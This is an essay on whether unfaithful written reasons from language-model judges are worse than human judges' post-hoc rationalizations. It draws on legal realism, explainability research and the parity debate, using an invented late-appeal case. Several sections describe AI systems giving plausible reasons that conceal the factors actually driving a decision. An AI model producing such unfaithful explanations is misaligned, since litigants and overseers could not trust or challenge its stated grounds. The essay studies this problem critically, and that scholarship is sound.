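# Are AI-written judicial reasons any worse than human rationalizations?

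## What do judges' written reasons do, and when are they unfaithful?

In a judicial opinion, a judge explains the outcome of a case. The parties read it to learn why one of them lost, higher courts read it to look for mistakes, and later judges read it for guidance. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write such opinions, and a few judges have already used them in preparing their own, as Hendrickx recounts in *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation* (2024). Critics of AI judges object that a model's written reasons need not report what produced its decision. One reply, the parity argument, is that human judges also decide first and justify afterwards, so unfaithful reasons are no additional defect in a machine. Assessing that reply requires knowing what written reasons are for and what would make them unfaithful.

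### What an opinion contains

In an invented case, a tenant wants a tribunal (a body created by statute to settle a particular type of dispute) to review a rent increase. The rules give her fourteen days to appeal, but let the tribunal accept a late appeal if she had "good cause" for the delay. She lodges hers on day sixteen. She was in hospital from day ten to day fifteen. Her landlord asks the tribunal not to accept the appeal.

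An opinion on this point has four parts. The tribunal finds the facts: the dates, the hospital stay and how ill she was. It states the rule that an appeal must be filed within fourteen days unless there was good cause for the delay. It applies the rule to the facts, perhaps by reasoning that someone who spent the last five days of the period on a ward and filed the day after discharge had good cause. Then it announces the outcome and admits the appeal.

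*Guide to Reason Writing in Tribunals* (Cooper, 2015), an official manual for tribunal judges in England and Wales, lists giving reasons as the last step, after the decision. The tribunal identifies the issues, examines the evidence, finds the facts, draws inferences, applies the law, reaches a decision and then provides the reasons for it.

### What the reasons are for

Written reasons are primarily for the losing party. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Practice Direction from the Senior President of Tribunals*, issued in June 2024, requires reasons to explain to the parties why they won or lost. It covers the UK tribunal that hears first appeals about benefits, tax, immigration and much else. It includes procedural rulings, so it would apply to a decision on a late appeal of this kind. A landlord who reads that the hospital stay settled the matter knows what he would have had to disprove.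 He can also work out whether to appeal, and the higher tribunal can check whether the lower one made an error of law.

Reasons also reach people outside the case. In a 2005 lecture quoted by Cooper, Lord Hope, then a judge in the House of Lords, said his readers included other judges deciding similar cases, practising lawyers, academics and the public. Reasons must be published to reach these readers, and tribunals that hear mental health cases normally publish nothing.

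The duty to give reasons is also supposed to affect how judges decide. Stephen Sedley, an English judge quoted by Cooper, wrote from experience, without giving figures, that formulating acceptable reasons sometimes leads a decision-maker to the opposite conclusion from the one they began with. The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Flannery v Halifax Estate Agencies*, in a passage reprinted by the legal publisher Legal Action Group. It said that a duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and makes the decision more likely to rest soundly on the evidence. Hendrickx adds the political point that unelected judges account for their power through the explanations they give.

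All of this seems to assume that the reasons in the document are the ones that led the judge to the outcome. A published decision's *stated reasons* are the grounds it gives for its outcome, and its *actual grounds* are the factors that in fact led the decision-maker to that outcome. Legal language often doesn't distinguish between the two. Under the Practice Direction, for example, a challenge to the adequacy of reasons should succeed only when the appeal body cannot understand the tribunal's "thought process".

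In practice, though, the appeal body has only the document and the record to go on. Hendrickx describes the duty to give reasons under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to a fair trial, as a formal duty to answer the parties' essential arguments, whether or not the judgment is correct. The Practice Direction does not usually require a tribunal to express every step of its reasoning. Cooper notes that when a party asks an employment tribunal to put its oral reasons in writing, the written version may contain different reasoning as long as the decision stays the same. A tribunal could therefore meet all these standards with reasons that played no part in its decision.

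### The realist charge

The legal realists, a group of American lawyers and judges active mainly in the 1920s and 1930s, held that judges do this routinely. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas, wrote that in a hard case he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, then looked for legal categories that would support the result. He called the written opinion the "apologia" for the decision. Jerome Frank, a lawyer, argued in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930) that judges, like other people, start from a tentative conclusion and work backward to premises. For example, Georgia's courts held that drunk drivers who injured someone could be guilty of "assault with intent to kill", while Iowa's courts insisted on an actual purpose to kill. The opinions discussed the meaning of intent, but Frank, relying on a study by a Professor Tulin,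 pointed to the penalties. Georgia's sentence for reckless driving was light and Iowa's was stiff, so the different readings let judges in both states impose about the same punishment.

A *post-hoc rationalization* is a justification that someone composes after a decision and that did not produce it. The realists did not think that opinions written this way were all worthless. Hutcheson's hunch came after he had read everything, and Frank accepted that legal rules suggest hunches and help judges check them. Frank thought a judge who could find no acceptable argument for a conclusion would normally drop it and seek another. *A Revised View of the Judicial Hunch* (Berger, 2013) draws on research that defines intuition as recognizing a pattern already in memory. If that is right, a hunch about the late appeal may be a quick application of the good-cause rule by a judge who has applied it many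 times, and the reasons the judge writes an hour later may describe that application quite well.

### How a language model produces reasons

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) defines a language model as a model that has learned from enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. To write an opinion, the model takes the case file and its instructions as input and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The system selects one piece, adds it to the end, and repeats the computation on the longer text until the document is complete. The same procedure produces both the verdict and the reasons for it, so it matters which comes first.

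In the verdict-first order, the system draws a verdict $v$ from $P(v \mid x)$, the probability of each verdict given the case file $x$, and then draws reasons $r$ from $P(r \mid x, v)$. When it outputs "appeal admitted", it has not yet written anything about hospitals, so no sentence about them can have influenced the verdict. The hospital record in the file may have influenced it, and the reasons may then cite that record correctly. But the system would also write fluent reasons for admitting the appeal if something else in the file had led to the verdict.

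In the other order, a language model writes a *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that comes before its answer. The system draws $r$ from $P(r \mid x)$ and then $v$ from $P(v \mid x, r)$. The reasons can now affect the verdict, because the model computes it from a text that includes them. But they may not, because the file $x$ is still part of the input and the model can draw on it directly. If $P(v \mid x, r)$ is the same whatever the reasoning text contains, the reasoning did not affect the verdict. A system may also keep its chain of thought private and publish a separate opinion written after the verdict, which again gives the reader verdict-first reasons.

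The order also matters for Sedley's point. A human judge who drafts reasons while the result is still open can discover that the intended result cannot be justified, and change it. A model that has already output its verdict can do this only if its designers let it redraft.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing), Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and *plausibility* as how convincing the explanation is to humans. By this definition, a judicial opinion is faithful to the degree that its stated reasons match the actual grounds for the decision, whether a person or a machine made it. Plausible reasons may be faithful or unfaithful. Their example is a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations to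 explain another component's decisions. Its training favours plausible explanations but doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Oana-Maria Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the answer. A tribunal's argument about hospital stays can be good law and still be a poor account of why the tribunal admitted the appeal. A judge who candidly reports a bad reason, on the other hand, has written a faithful opinion.

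Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot rate the faithfulness of an explanation by reading it, since anyone who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation. Readers rate its plausibility instead. Both points also apply to courts. Plausibility and faithfulness may well be somewhat related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) compared plausibility ratings with a measure of faithfulness on two language tasks and found a positive correlation, but urges caution because the sample was small. Such a correlation does not establish that any single opinion is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag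 (2026) explain in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* that such an explanation can hide biased or arbitrary reasoning behind an appearance of principle.

It also follows that faithfulness comes in degrees. Every explanation loses something by simplifying, and Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They propose asking how faithful a method is on a given task, or even a given input. A decision-maker's reasons might be faithful enough in disputes about deadlines but much less faithful in disputes about child custody.

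### The late appeal, decided three ways

Every opinion omits something, so an omission is a failure only if the omitted factor changed the outcome. An *undisclosed influence* is a factor that changed the outcome but is missing from the stated reasons. An *idle reason* is a stated reason that could have been removed or changed without affecting the outcome. The way to look for either is a *counterfactual test*, which means changing one factor, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a version for language models, in which researchers erase the parts of the input that an explanation marks as most relevant and check whether the decision changes.

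Suppose three tribunals each admit the tenant's appeal. One gives faithful reasons. It writes that she was in hospital until day fifteen and filed the next day, and that this is good cause. It would have refused the appeal without the hospital stay, and her manner at the hearing made no difference to the decision.

Another tribunal writes the same words, but its members liked the tenant, who was warm and funny at the hearing, and they would have refused an abrasive tenant with the same medical record. Her likeability is an undisclosed influence. The hospital stay was a real ground here too, so the opinion contains nothing false, but it leaves out the factor that a less charming tenant would most need to know about.

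A third tribunal relies on the hospital stay and is indifferent to her manner. It also cites the "overriding objective", the rule that tribunals must deal with cases fairly and justly. It would have admitted the appeal without that rule, so the citation is an idle reason.

| Version | Stated reasons | If she had not been in hospital | If she had been abrasive | If the overriding objective did not exist |
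|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Hospital stay | Refuses | Admits | Admits |
| Undisclosed influence | Hospital stay | Refuses | **Refuses** | Admits |
| Idle reason | Hospital stay; overriding objective | Refuses | Admits | **Admits** |

The faithful opinion and the one with the undisclosed influence are identical on paper, so careful reading cannot tell them apart. An appeal probably wouldn't either, because the members' liking for a tenant doesn't appear on the record. Appeals over lateness do succeed when the fault is on the record. In *MN v SSWP (II)* (2026), a lower tribunal had refused to extend the time for preparing a statement of reasons. The Upper Tribunal found the lower tribunal's reasons inadequate and its procedure unfair, because it had held a lack of details against the man without ever asking him for them.

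Frank described how sympathy can influence a decision in a way that is even harder to detect. He argued that a judge's likes and dislikes affect which witnesses the judge believes, long before any question of law arises. Suppose the tenant testifies that she was too ill to telephone anyone from the ward, and the tribunal believes her because it likes her. It then records her incapacity as a fact and relies on it. The stated reason does affect the outcome, since she would have lost without that finding, but the tribunal does not disclose that its sympathy led to the finding.

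An idle reason can mislead later litigants. The extra citation doesn't harm the landlord in the third version, but the next tenant who files late, with no hospital stay to point to, may read the opinion and build her case on the overriding objective. The test can also miss reasons that mattered. Suppose the tribunal had two grounds, the hospital stay and a postal strike, and either would have been enough. The appeal would still succeed if one were removed, so each looks idle when tested alone, but it would fail if both were removed. A tester who changes only one factor at a time would wrongly conclude that neither ground mattered.

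## How does the argument from human rationalization run?

Suppose a language model had decided the tenant's late appeal, and its opinion left out an undisclosed influence. Defenders of the parity argument grant that this could happen. They add that the human tribunal whose members liked the tenant did the same. In full, the argument runs:

1. Human judges' stated reasons often do not report their actual grounds.
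2. The law accepts those reasons all the same.
3. A language model's stated reasons are unfaithful in the same way, and no more so.
4. Like defects should be judged alike.

So the unfaithfulness of machine-made reasons is no additional objection to them.

### What would support each premise

Premise 1 is a claim about how often judges' reasons fail to state their actual grounds. Hutcheson's account of his hunches is testimony from one judge, and Frank inferred what moved the Georgia and Iowa courts from the penalties in those states, so neither shows how often this happens. Better evidence would come from experiments in which judges get the same case with one factor changed, and researchers check whether the outcome shifts and whether the written reasons mention that factor.

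Premise 2 is a claim about law, so statutes and judgments can settle much of it. But "accepts" could mean either that it doesn't matter in law whether stated reasons match actual grounds, or that it matters but courts have no means of checking. Lopes (2025), in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, describes how the European Court of Human Rights handles complaints that a judge was biased. The Court asks whether the judge held a personal prejudice, but presumes not until someone proves otherwise, and it acknowledges that such proof is hard to obtain. It therefore also asks whether the tribunal offered enough guarantees to exclude legitimate doubt. If actual grounds didn't matter, the Court would have no reason to ask about prejudice. At least where the hidden ground is prejudice, the law seems to tolerate unfaithful reasons because courts can't detect them.

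Premise 3 compares judges with models, so supporting it requires applying the same test to both, ideally on the same cases. Separate evidence that judges rationalize and that models do would not show which does so more. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict the decisions they explain.

Premise 4 is a moral principle that few people would deny as stated. The difficulty is showing that the two defects are alike. They might occur equally often but differ in how much harm they conceal or how easily someone could fix them.

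### The complaint about a double standard

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) made this argument prominent, and Hill describes the paper as important and widely cited. It responded to proposals such as one from a House of Lords committee in 2018. The committee considered it unacceptable to deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. It was willing to delay the use of neural networks, which include language models, until they could give such explanations.

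Zerilli and colleagues object that no human meets this standard. People who explain a decision give a few practical reasons and leave out the underlying brain processes. In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's terms, they explain from the *intentional stance*, which treats behaviour as the product of beliefs and desires, rather than the *design stance*, which describes how a system's parts work together. Zerilli and colleagues think people are owed intentional-stance explanations of machines' decisions too. For example, a car insurer's program might show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night.

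Zerilli and colleagues apply the point to judges, repeating the legal realists' charge that judges may settle on an outcome first and look for precedents afterwards. They add that appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of which witnesses to believe. They also cite a review of research which found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. They conclude that the standard of transparency should depend on what is at stake in a decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

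The insurance example sets a higher standard than it seems to, because it gives the result of a counterfactual test. If it is true, the factor it names did affect the outcome. Judicial opinions seldom contain such a result.

Zerilli and colleagues show that people are "frequently mistaken" about their own motives, and on that basis reject the view that human decisions are more transparent than algorithmic ones. Peters points out that this does not follow, because machine explanations could be wrong even more often.

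In the later paper *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli accepts that explanations of machine decisions are often easy to understand without being faithful to the computation, and defends this as broadly the right approach. As Peters reports the view, an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict the system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as human explanations let them predict human decisions. In Peters's example, a system predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while a separate program explains its predictions by citing age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation predicts the outputs fairly well, so it could meet this standard. Yet age played no part in the predictions, and the explanation doesn't disclose the influence of ethnicity. A defendant would have good grounds to complain about the explanation, however well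 it predicted the outputs.

### Four problems in one black box

*The black box problem revisited* (Brożek, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives a legal version of the parity argument. A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe without seeing how it gets from one to the other. Brożek and colleagues think that worries about black boxes in court treat four separate problems as one: opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification. They dismiss two of these problems, opacity and justification.

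Opacity is the inability to see how a system reached its output. In the argument's example, an algorithm recommends sentences for repeat offenders, using a database too large for anyone to read in a lifetime. Its designers know that it looks for patterns, but not which pattern led to a given sentence. Perhaps it found that highly intelligent offenders without permanent jobs are more likely to reoffend. But nobody can be sure which pattern a human judge relied on either, if the psychology is read as showing that people make most of their decisions unconsciously. Programmers do know how the algorithm finds patterns, whereas scientists are still trying to discover how the brain does. On this argument, the mind is therefore more opaque than the algorithm.

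That is a fair comparison of how much we know about the two mechanisms in general, but it is less useful to an offender who wants to know why his sentence was longer than someone else's. Brożek and colleagues concede that the algorithm's designers may not be able to answer that question.

On this account, the strangeness of AI is a real and lasting problem. People explain one another's behaviour through beliefs, desires and intentions, which philosophers call folk psychology. Such explanations make a judge's decision seem intelligible even when its causes are unknown. An algorithm does not fit this scheme, and people who know that a "soulless" program produced a result find it hard to think of the result as a decision. If this is right, people demand explanations from AI because machines that decide are deeply unfamiliar, and they would keep demanding them even if machines were less opaque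 than judges.

In their view, unpredictability is also real. Nobody would question a very complicated network that added numbers up to 100 and had never made a mistake, because everyone expects its answers. But the appeal of machine learning is that it might find things people miss, and those results will be surprising.

The justification problem depends on what makes a decision justified. Lawyers traditionally picture a judge reasoning from rules and facts to a result. Cognitive science, as Brożek and colleagues summarize it, suggests that the result usually comes first and conscious argument mostly defends it or has limited influence on it. If a decision is justified only when good reasoning produced it, a machine's unexplained output fails the test, and so presumably do many human judgments. If a decision is justified when someone can defend it afterwards, a machine's decisions can pass.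 Brożek and colleagues prefer this more permissive test, and they sketch a system in which one component decides and another looks for a legal justification. They acknowledge that the problem remains for anyone who thinks that how a judge reaches a decision helps to justify it.

They conclude that the law need not require more explanation from AI than from people, "at least when black boxes perform no worse than humans". This supports premises 1 and 2 more than premise 3. They draw heavily on general research about decision-making and do not measure how often judges or machines give unfaithful reasons. They also had in mind pattern-finding programs with a justification component attached. A language model that writes its own opinion may give more or less faithful reasons than such a system.

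### Two arguments under one label

The argument holds that every decision-maker is a black box, so an inscrutable machine raises no special concern. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, call this "universal inscrutability" and reject it. Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, defend it under the same name, on the ground that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters. The name covers two arguments that need different evidence.

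The opacity version of the argument is that nobody can inspect either a human mind or a machine's. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways a machine can be opaque. It may be opaque in practice, because it has too many connections for even an expert to check, or in principle, because no human is in a position to understand it. The rationalization version is that judges and models both write reasons after deciding, and that those reasons often don't reflect what led to the decision.

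The opacity version does not imply the rationalization version, because a tribunal can be opaque and still give faithful reasons. Its members' brains might be completely closed to inspection, yet in a thousand counterfactual tests its decisions might change whenever a factor it has cited changes, and never when anything else does. Stated reasons can also be false when the decision process is open to inspection. For example, a ten-line program that anyone can read could reject every appeal filed after day fourteen and print a paragraph saying that it has carefully considered whether there was good cause.

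For the same reason, a judge and a model could be equally opaque without being equally faithful, so facts about the brain's complexity do little to support premise 3. The rationalization version needs evidence about the reasons people give. Peters recounts how the philosopher Buckner uses such evidence, from "choice blindness" experiments, to argue for parity. In one experiment, participants looked at two photographs and picked the more attractive face. The experimenter secretly switched the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Those reasons can hardly have been their actual grounds. The experiment doesn't show how often the same thing happens to a judge who has studied a file and heard argument from both sides.

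Critics complain that an AI judge's written reasons may be untrue, and only the rationalization version of the argument answers that complaint. A critic who objects instead that nobody can look inside an AI judge may have to withdraw that objection if nobody can look inside a human judge either.

### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion is narrow and doesn't show that courts would do better to replace judges with AI. Lopes, who opposes the argument from human rationalization, reports that some people go further and argue for replacement because judges are already biased and inscrutable. But a model could be exactly as faithful as a judge and still make more legal errors, favour the company that built it, or repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. Lopes illustrates the danger of scale with Horizon, an accounting system whose faulty data led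 the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute more than 900 sub-postmasters.

The argument also compares a judge with a machine that replaces the judge. When a judge instead consults a machine, the two kinds of unfaithfulness can combine. In *State v Loomis* (2016), a defendant challenged his sentence because the judge had seen a risk score calculated by commercial software. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the challenge, noting that the score was only one factor. Lopes replies that nobody can establish how much the score influenced the judge. The software's workings were also secret, so it would have helped the defendant little to know that the software was no more opaque than the judge.

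Hill argues in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that even if AI systems are as transparent as people, what remains hidden may be worse. Hidden human processes are fairly stable and similar from one person to the next, he claims, while AI systems learn from very different data and change quickly, so they may discriminate in new ways. A landlord's lawyer knows that a tribunal might take a liking to a charming tenant, but she would be much less likely to suspect that the formatting of a medical record had influenced a model.

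Hill is right that premise 4 requires more than equal rates of unfaithfulness. If one decision-maker's hidden grounds are harder to anticipate than another's, litigants will find them harder to challenge. But Hill gives no measurements of how stable human or machine processes are, and judges certainly differ from one another.

Premise 2 is also weaker than it looks if the law tolerates human rationalization only because it had no alternative. Until recently, there was nobody but humans to appoint as judges. Courts also hear eyewitnesses, although memory is unreliable, because often nobody else saw what happened. But if a manufacturer could easily have built a more accurate security camera, it couldn't defend the one it built by saying that eyewitnesses are wrong just as often.

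Defenders of parity reasonably answer that if the only choice is between a judge and a model that rationalize to the same degree, unfaithfulness gives no reason to prefer the judge. I think that is right as a comparison between the two, but it would no longer excuse the model if someone could build a more faithful one at a reasonable cost.

### The case for asking more of machines

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard in a reply to Zerilli and colleagues. They begin with the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. The aircraft's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the system pushed the nose down. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct it. That explanation leaves out what engineers most needed to know, that a single faulty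 sensor could cause a disaster. So at least some machine decisions call for an explanation from the design stance.

One answer is that this is also true of people. Günther and Kasirzadeh consider a patient who swears involuntarily because of a neurological disorder, where the right explanation is the disorder, not a wish to insult. They reply that we often can't explain human behaviour in terms of the brain's design, but we can usually say much more about the design of an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues agree that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. By that principle, if machines can be made more transparent than people, they should be. Designers can also change an algorithm far more easily than anyone can change a brain, and they are more responsible for what it does.

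How much more is feasible depends on the system. A developer can read every number in a neural network and still not know why it admitted a particular appeal. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* argues more generally that a machine can have too many connections for even competent people to understand it. The advantage Günther and Kasirzadeh describe is clearest for simple algorithms and may be much smaller for a large language model.

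Their other argument is about networks that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs and reasons at all. An image classifier might detect dogs partly by computing a quantity such as

$$x_1^7 \cdot \frac{1}{x_2^3} \cdot x_4 \cdot \sqrt[3]{x_5},$$

where each $x_i$ is the colour value of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this quantity. An explanation program could offer an approximation in words, but nobody could verify that the approximation was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that for such systems only a design explanation will do.

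A defender of parity can respond that nobody knows how to translate the activity of individual neurons into beliefs either, yet we routinely explain judges' decisions by their beliefs. Unlike the dog classifier, a language model also produces reasons in ordinary legal language. But those reasons may not accurately describe the model's computation, which brings the dispute back to premise 3.

The point about control seems to me the strongest part of their case. A judge may be unable to discover that liking a tenant affected the outcome. A company that could make its model's reasons more faithful at a reasonable cost, but chooses not to, has less excuse than the judge. Unfaithfulness would then be an extra objection to the machine even if judges' reasons were unfaithful equally often.

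### Raising the standard for both

Premise 4 requires equal treatment but leaves open how strict that treatment should be. Someone who accepts the first three premises could conclude that courts should trust human reasons less. Zerilli and colleagues go partway toward this conclusion, since they would apply the most demanding audits to high-stakes decisions by people and machines alike. Slosser and Olsen add that people's unreliability about their own decisions is a major reason the law came to require explained and reviewable decisions.

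A court service could, for example, compare a tribunal's rulings on several hundred late appeals and look for influences its opinions don't mention. This might show that likeable tenants do better overall. It could not establish whether this tenant would have lost if she had been abrasive, because the same members cannot rehear her case without remembering the first hearing. Only a machine could comply with a rule that required rehearing every case with such a detail changed, even if the rule applied equally to judges on paper.

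## If the reasons are good, does it matter how the decision was reached?

According to the parity argument, unfaithful reasons are a defect that judges and machines share. A bolder defence of AI judges is that unfaithful reasons are not a defect. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that legally supports a decision, regardless of who gives it or what moved them. A *motivating reason* is a consideration that the decision-maker acted on. If the law requires only justifying reasons, a well-argued rationalization is as good as a sincere opinion, so it doesn't matter whether judges or models rationalize more.

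### Discovery and justification

This defence draws on a distinction that Richard Wasserstrom, a lawyer and philosopher, made prominent in legal theory with *The Judicial Decision* (1961). He separated the question of how a judge arrives at a decision (discovery) from the question of whether anyone can show that it is right in law (justification). Wasserstrom wanted to settle the quarrel between the realists and the formalists, who pictured judges deducing results from legal rules. Hutcheson could be right that judges wait for a hunch, and a formalist could also be right that the result must follow from the law, because the first claim is about discovery and the second is about justification.

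The usual comparison is with science. If a vaccine protected people in trials, nobody would reject it because the chemist had drawn its formula out of a hat. But a trial can fail no matter what the chemist hopes. A judicial opinion is a weaker check because the person who chose the result also writes the argument for it.

Silveira (2014), in *Discovery and Justification of Judicial Decisions*, argues that ambiguous terms have muddled the debate over how sharply to separate discovery from justification. Trying to write up a decision can belong to both. Suppose a judge has a hunch that the tenant's late appeal should succeed, but would drop it if no respectable argument turned up during the writing. The tenant's hospital stay may not have produced the hunch, but without it the judge would have refused the appeal, so by a counterfactual test it is an actual ground for the decision. Another judge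 might have written up the same hunch even without a respectable argument. The two opinions could be identical, but only the first judge's reasons influenced the result.

### Volokh's competition

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, applies the distinction to machines in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that people should evaluate an AI judge's output and ignore its method. He offers this as a thought experiment and concedes that programs might never write a persuasive legal argument of any complexity. Language models now write opinions, so courts could try this approach.

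Volokh proposes a competition modelled on the folk tale of John Henry, who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers each carry out ten tasks, and a panel of ten experts grades the results without knowing which are the program's. If the program does at least as well as the average human, it is good enough to replace one. To test judicial opinions, the panel might consist of retired judges, who would decide which opinions persuade them. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness because experts disagree about what is correct, and even a single expert may find several answers defensible. To count as persuasive, an opinion must lead the evaluators to agree with its result, not just admire its craft.

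Volokh also sketches how a machine that writes good legal briefs could become a judge. It would write the best opinion it could for each possible result, estimate how persuasive each one was, and adopt the winner. Let $R$ be the set of possible results, $M(r)$ the most persuasive opinion for result $r$, and $P$ the persuasiveness of an opinion. The machine chooses a result $r^*$ such that

$$P(M(r^*)) \ge P(M(r)) \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

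In this design, the reasons would have some influence, because a weaker argument for admitting the appeal could change the outcome. But the opinion would still leave out the persuasion score that decided the case. If the scoring component favoured long opinions or confident prose, that would be an undisclosed influence.

Volokh accepts that an AI judge's opinion may not report the actual grounds for its decision. He says he took care to ask an AI judge only for reasons that support its result, not for an explanation of why it reached that result. He thinks human judges are similar, since they often can't say with confidence why they believed a particular witness.

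Some of Volokh's other views are hard to square with judging only the output. He would condemn a judge who picked a result to please voters before an election, even though that judge's opinion might persuade the whole panel. He answers that a machine has no career to advance and no real views to betray, so it can't be insincere in this way. But part of the problem with that judge is that something irrelevant decided the case, and that can happen with a machine too. To guard against it, Volokh would give the program the same case twice, changing only a witness's demographic details, and adjust the program if it could not convincingly explain a different result. This counterfactual test would be unnecessary if a persuasive opinion were enough.

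### Whose reasons does the law require?

Sarid and Ben-Zvi hold that what moved the decision-maker matters in law. They distinguish motivating and justifying reasons from causes. In their example, a lactose-intolerant woman refuses a piece of cake because she wrongly believes it contains milk. Her belief gives her a motivating reason to refuse, but she has no justifying reason, since the cake would not have harmed her. A description of the neurons firing in her brain would explain what caused her refusal, but it would give neither kind of reason because it would not count for or against refusing. So when defenders of AI point out that brains are as inscrutable as algorithms, Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that people ask officials for their reasons, not for brain scans, and that officials can usually give those reasons.

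Their main legal example is *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019). The US Secretary of Commerce had decided to put a citizenship question back into the 2020 census, and the Supreme Court examined his actual reasons for doing so. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications". The Court accepted that the evidence could support the Secretary's choice, but found that his stated reason, enforcing voting rights law, was contrived, and sent the decision back to the agency. In American administrative law, a defensible decision can therefore fail because the reason given for it was not the real one. Such cases are rare, because courts look beyond an agency's official record only after a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour.

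In their reply to Sarid and Ben-Zvi, Slosser and Olsen agree that nobody needs a causal account of the brain, but they object to the link between motivation and justification. A system with no motives can still produce considerations that legally support a decision, and a human official's motives may have nothing to do with what justifies the decision. They also think Sarid and Ben-Zvi are trying to explain the wrong thing. The law requires an explanation of the institution's decision, not of the official who made it. For example, an officer defending a refusal of benefits reconstructs the agency's grounds and leaves out her own state of mind.

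This describes much of ordinary administration well. An official who inherits a colleague's file can defend the decision in it without knowing what the colleague was thinking. The account fits the census case less well, because the institution had given an official reason and the Court still asked whether it was genuine. Slosser and Olsen allow that an institution's motivation may count, but they don't say how to identify it except from official documents or from whatever moved the people and machines that act for it. Suppose a benefits office refuses foreign applicants more readily than others and sends each of them a letter with impeccable reasons. Those reasons would not answer the complaint that the office treats foreign applicants differently.

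Sarid and Ben-Zvi admit that people sometimes give false reasons, knowingly or not, but reply that occasional errors don't make human reasoning inscrutable and that people can usually reveal what motivates them. Proponents of the parity argument dispute exactly that, and Sarid and Ben-Zvi offer no measurements to support it. They were also writing about algorithms that make predictions, such as whether someone will reoffend, without giving reasons. A language model does produce an answer when asked why, so the dispute is over whether that answer is true.

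Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, proposed a test for machine-made reasons a year before Sarid and Ben-Zvi's article appeared. A caseworker and an algorithm each draft a decision on the same case. A senior civil servant picks the more convincing draft without knowing which is which, then finalizes and signs it. The final decision is added to the algorithm's training data. Slosser would use this only for routine decisions on paper, such as land use, consumer complaints and some benefits. He acknowledges that applicants may distrust a machine's letter even if a person would have written exactly the same words. He also worries that holding machines to the current human standard could entrench it. That standard is low, as refused applicants often get stock wording which says that the information provided did not meet the criteria.

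This procedure has the advantage that a person reads the reasons before deciding and may actually be persuaded by them. But the senior official can judge only how plausible a draft is, and would have no basis for choosing between the faithful tribunal's opinion and the identical one from the tribunal that liked the tenant. Training the algorithm on the winning drafts would also teach it to write whatever convinces senior officials, which could make unfaithful drafts harder to catch.

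### The right outcome on the wrong basis

In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that a judge must reach the correct outcome on the right type of basis. He imagines two judges who can predict, word for word, what a human judge would have written. A Martian does it by tracking every particle in the universe, and a "syntax monster" does it from statistical patterns in existing texts. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings and issues an opinion that looks like any other. If Tom asked for the real basis of the ruling, the Martian could cite only the arrangement of particles, and the monster could cite only the frequency of certain strings of letters. Neither answer addresses whether Tom ought to pay. Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks AI judges are in the same position as the monster, however accurate they become, because they decide by correlation.

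His standard for human judges is low. Even someone who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets it, because "there is a rule" is at least the right sort of answer. He replies to Volokh that adding a justification afterwards doesn't change the basis of a decision, any more than it would if a bystander had added it. He also argues that in hard cases, where the law doesn't fix one right answer in advance, an outcome is right partly because it came from a process that people can defend. In his view, a process that decides on reasons is easier to defend than one that follows patterns in text, even if the second produces a well-written justification.

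The argument about hard cases is strong, but his account of machines is open to doubt. He describes judges in terms of reasons and machines in terms of statistics, on the grounds that conscious reasoning does not reduce to brain activity, while an algorithm's processing does reduce to the electronics that run it. Yet a statistical system's verdicts, like those of an opaque tribunal, might change if and only if the legally relevant facts change. Its use of correlations would then be a poor reason to deny that legal rules played any part in its decisions. Only experiments can show whether real models behave this way.

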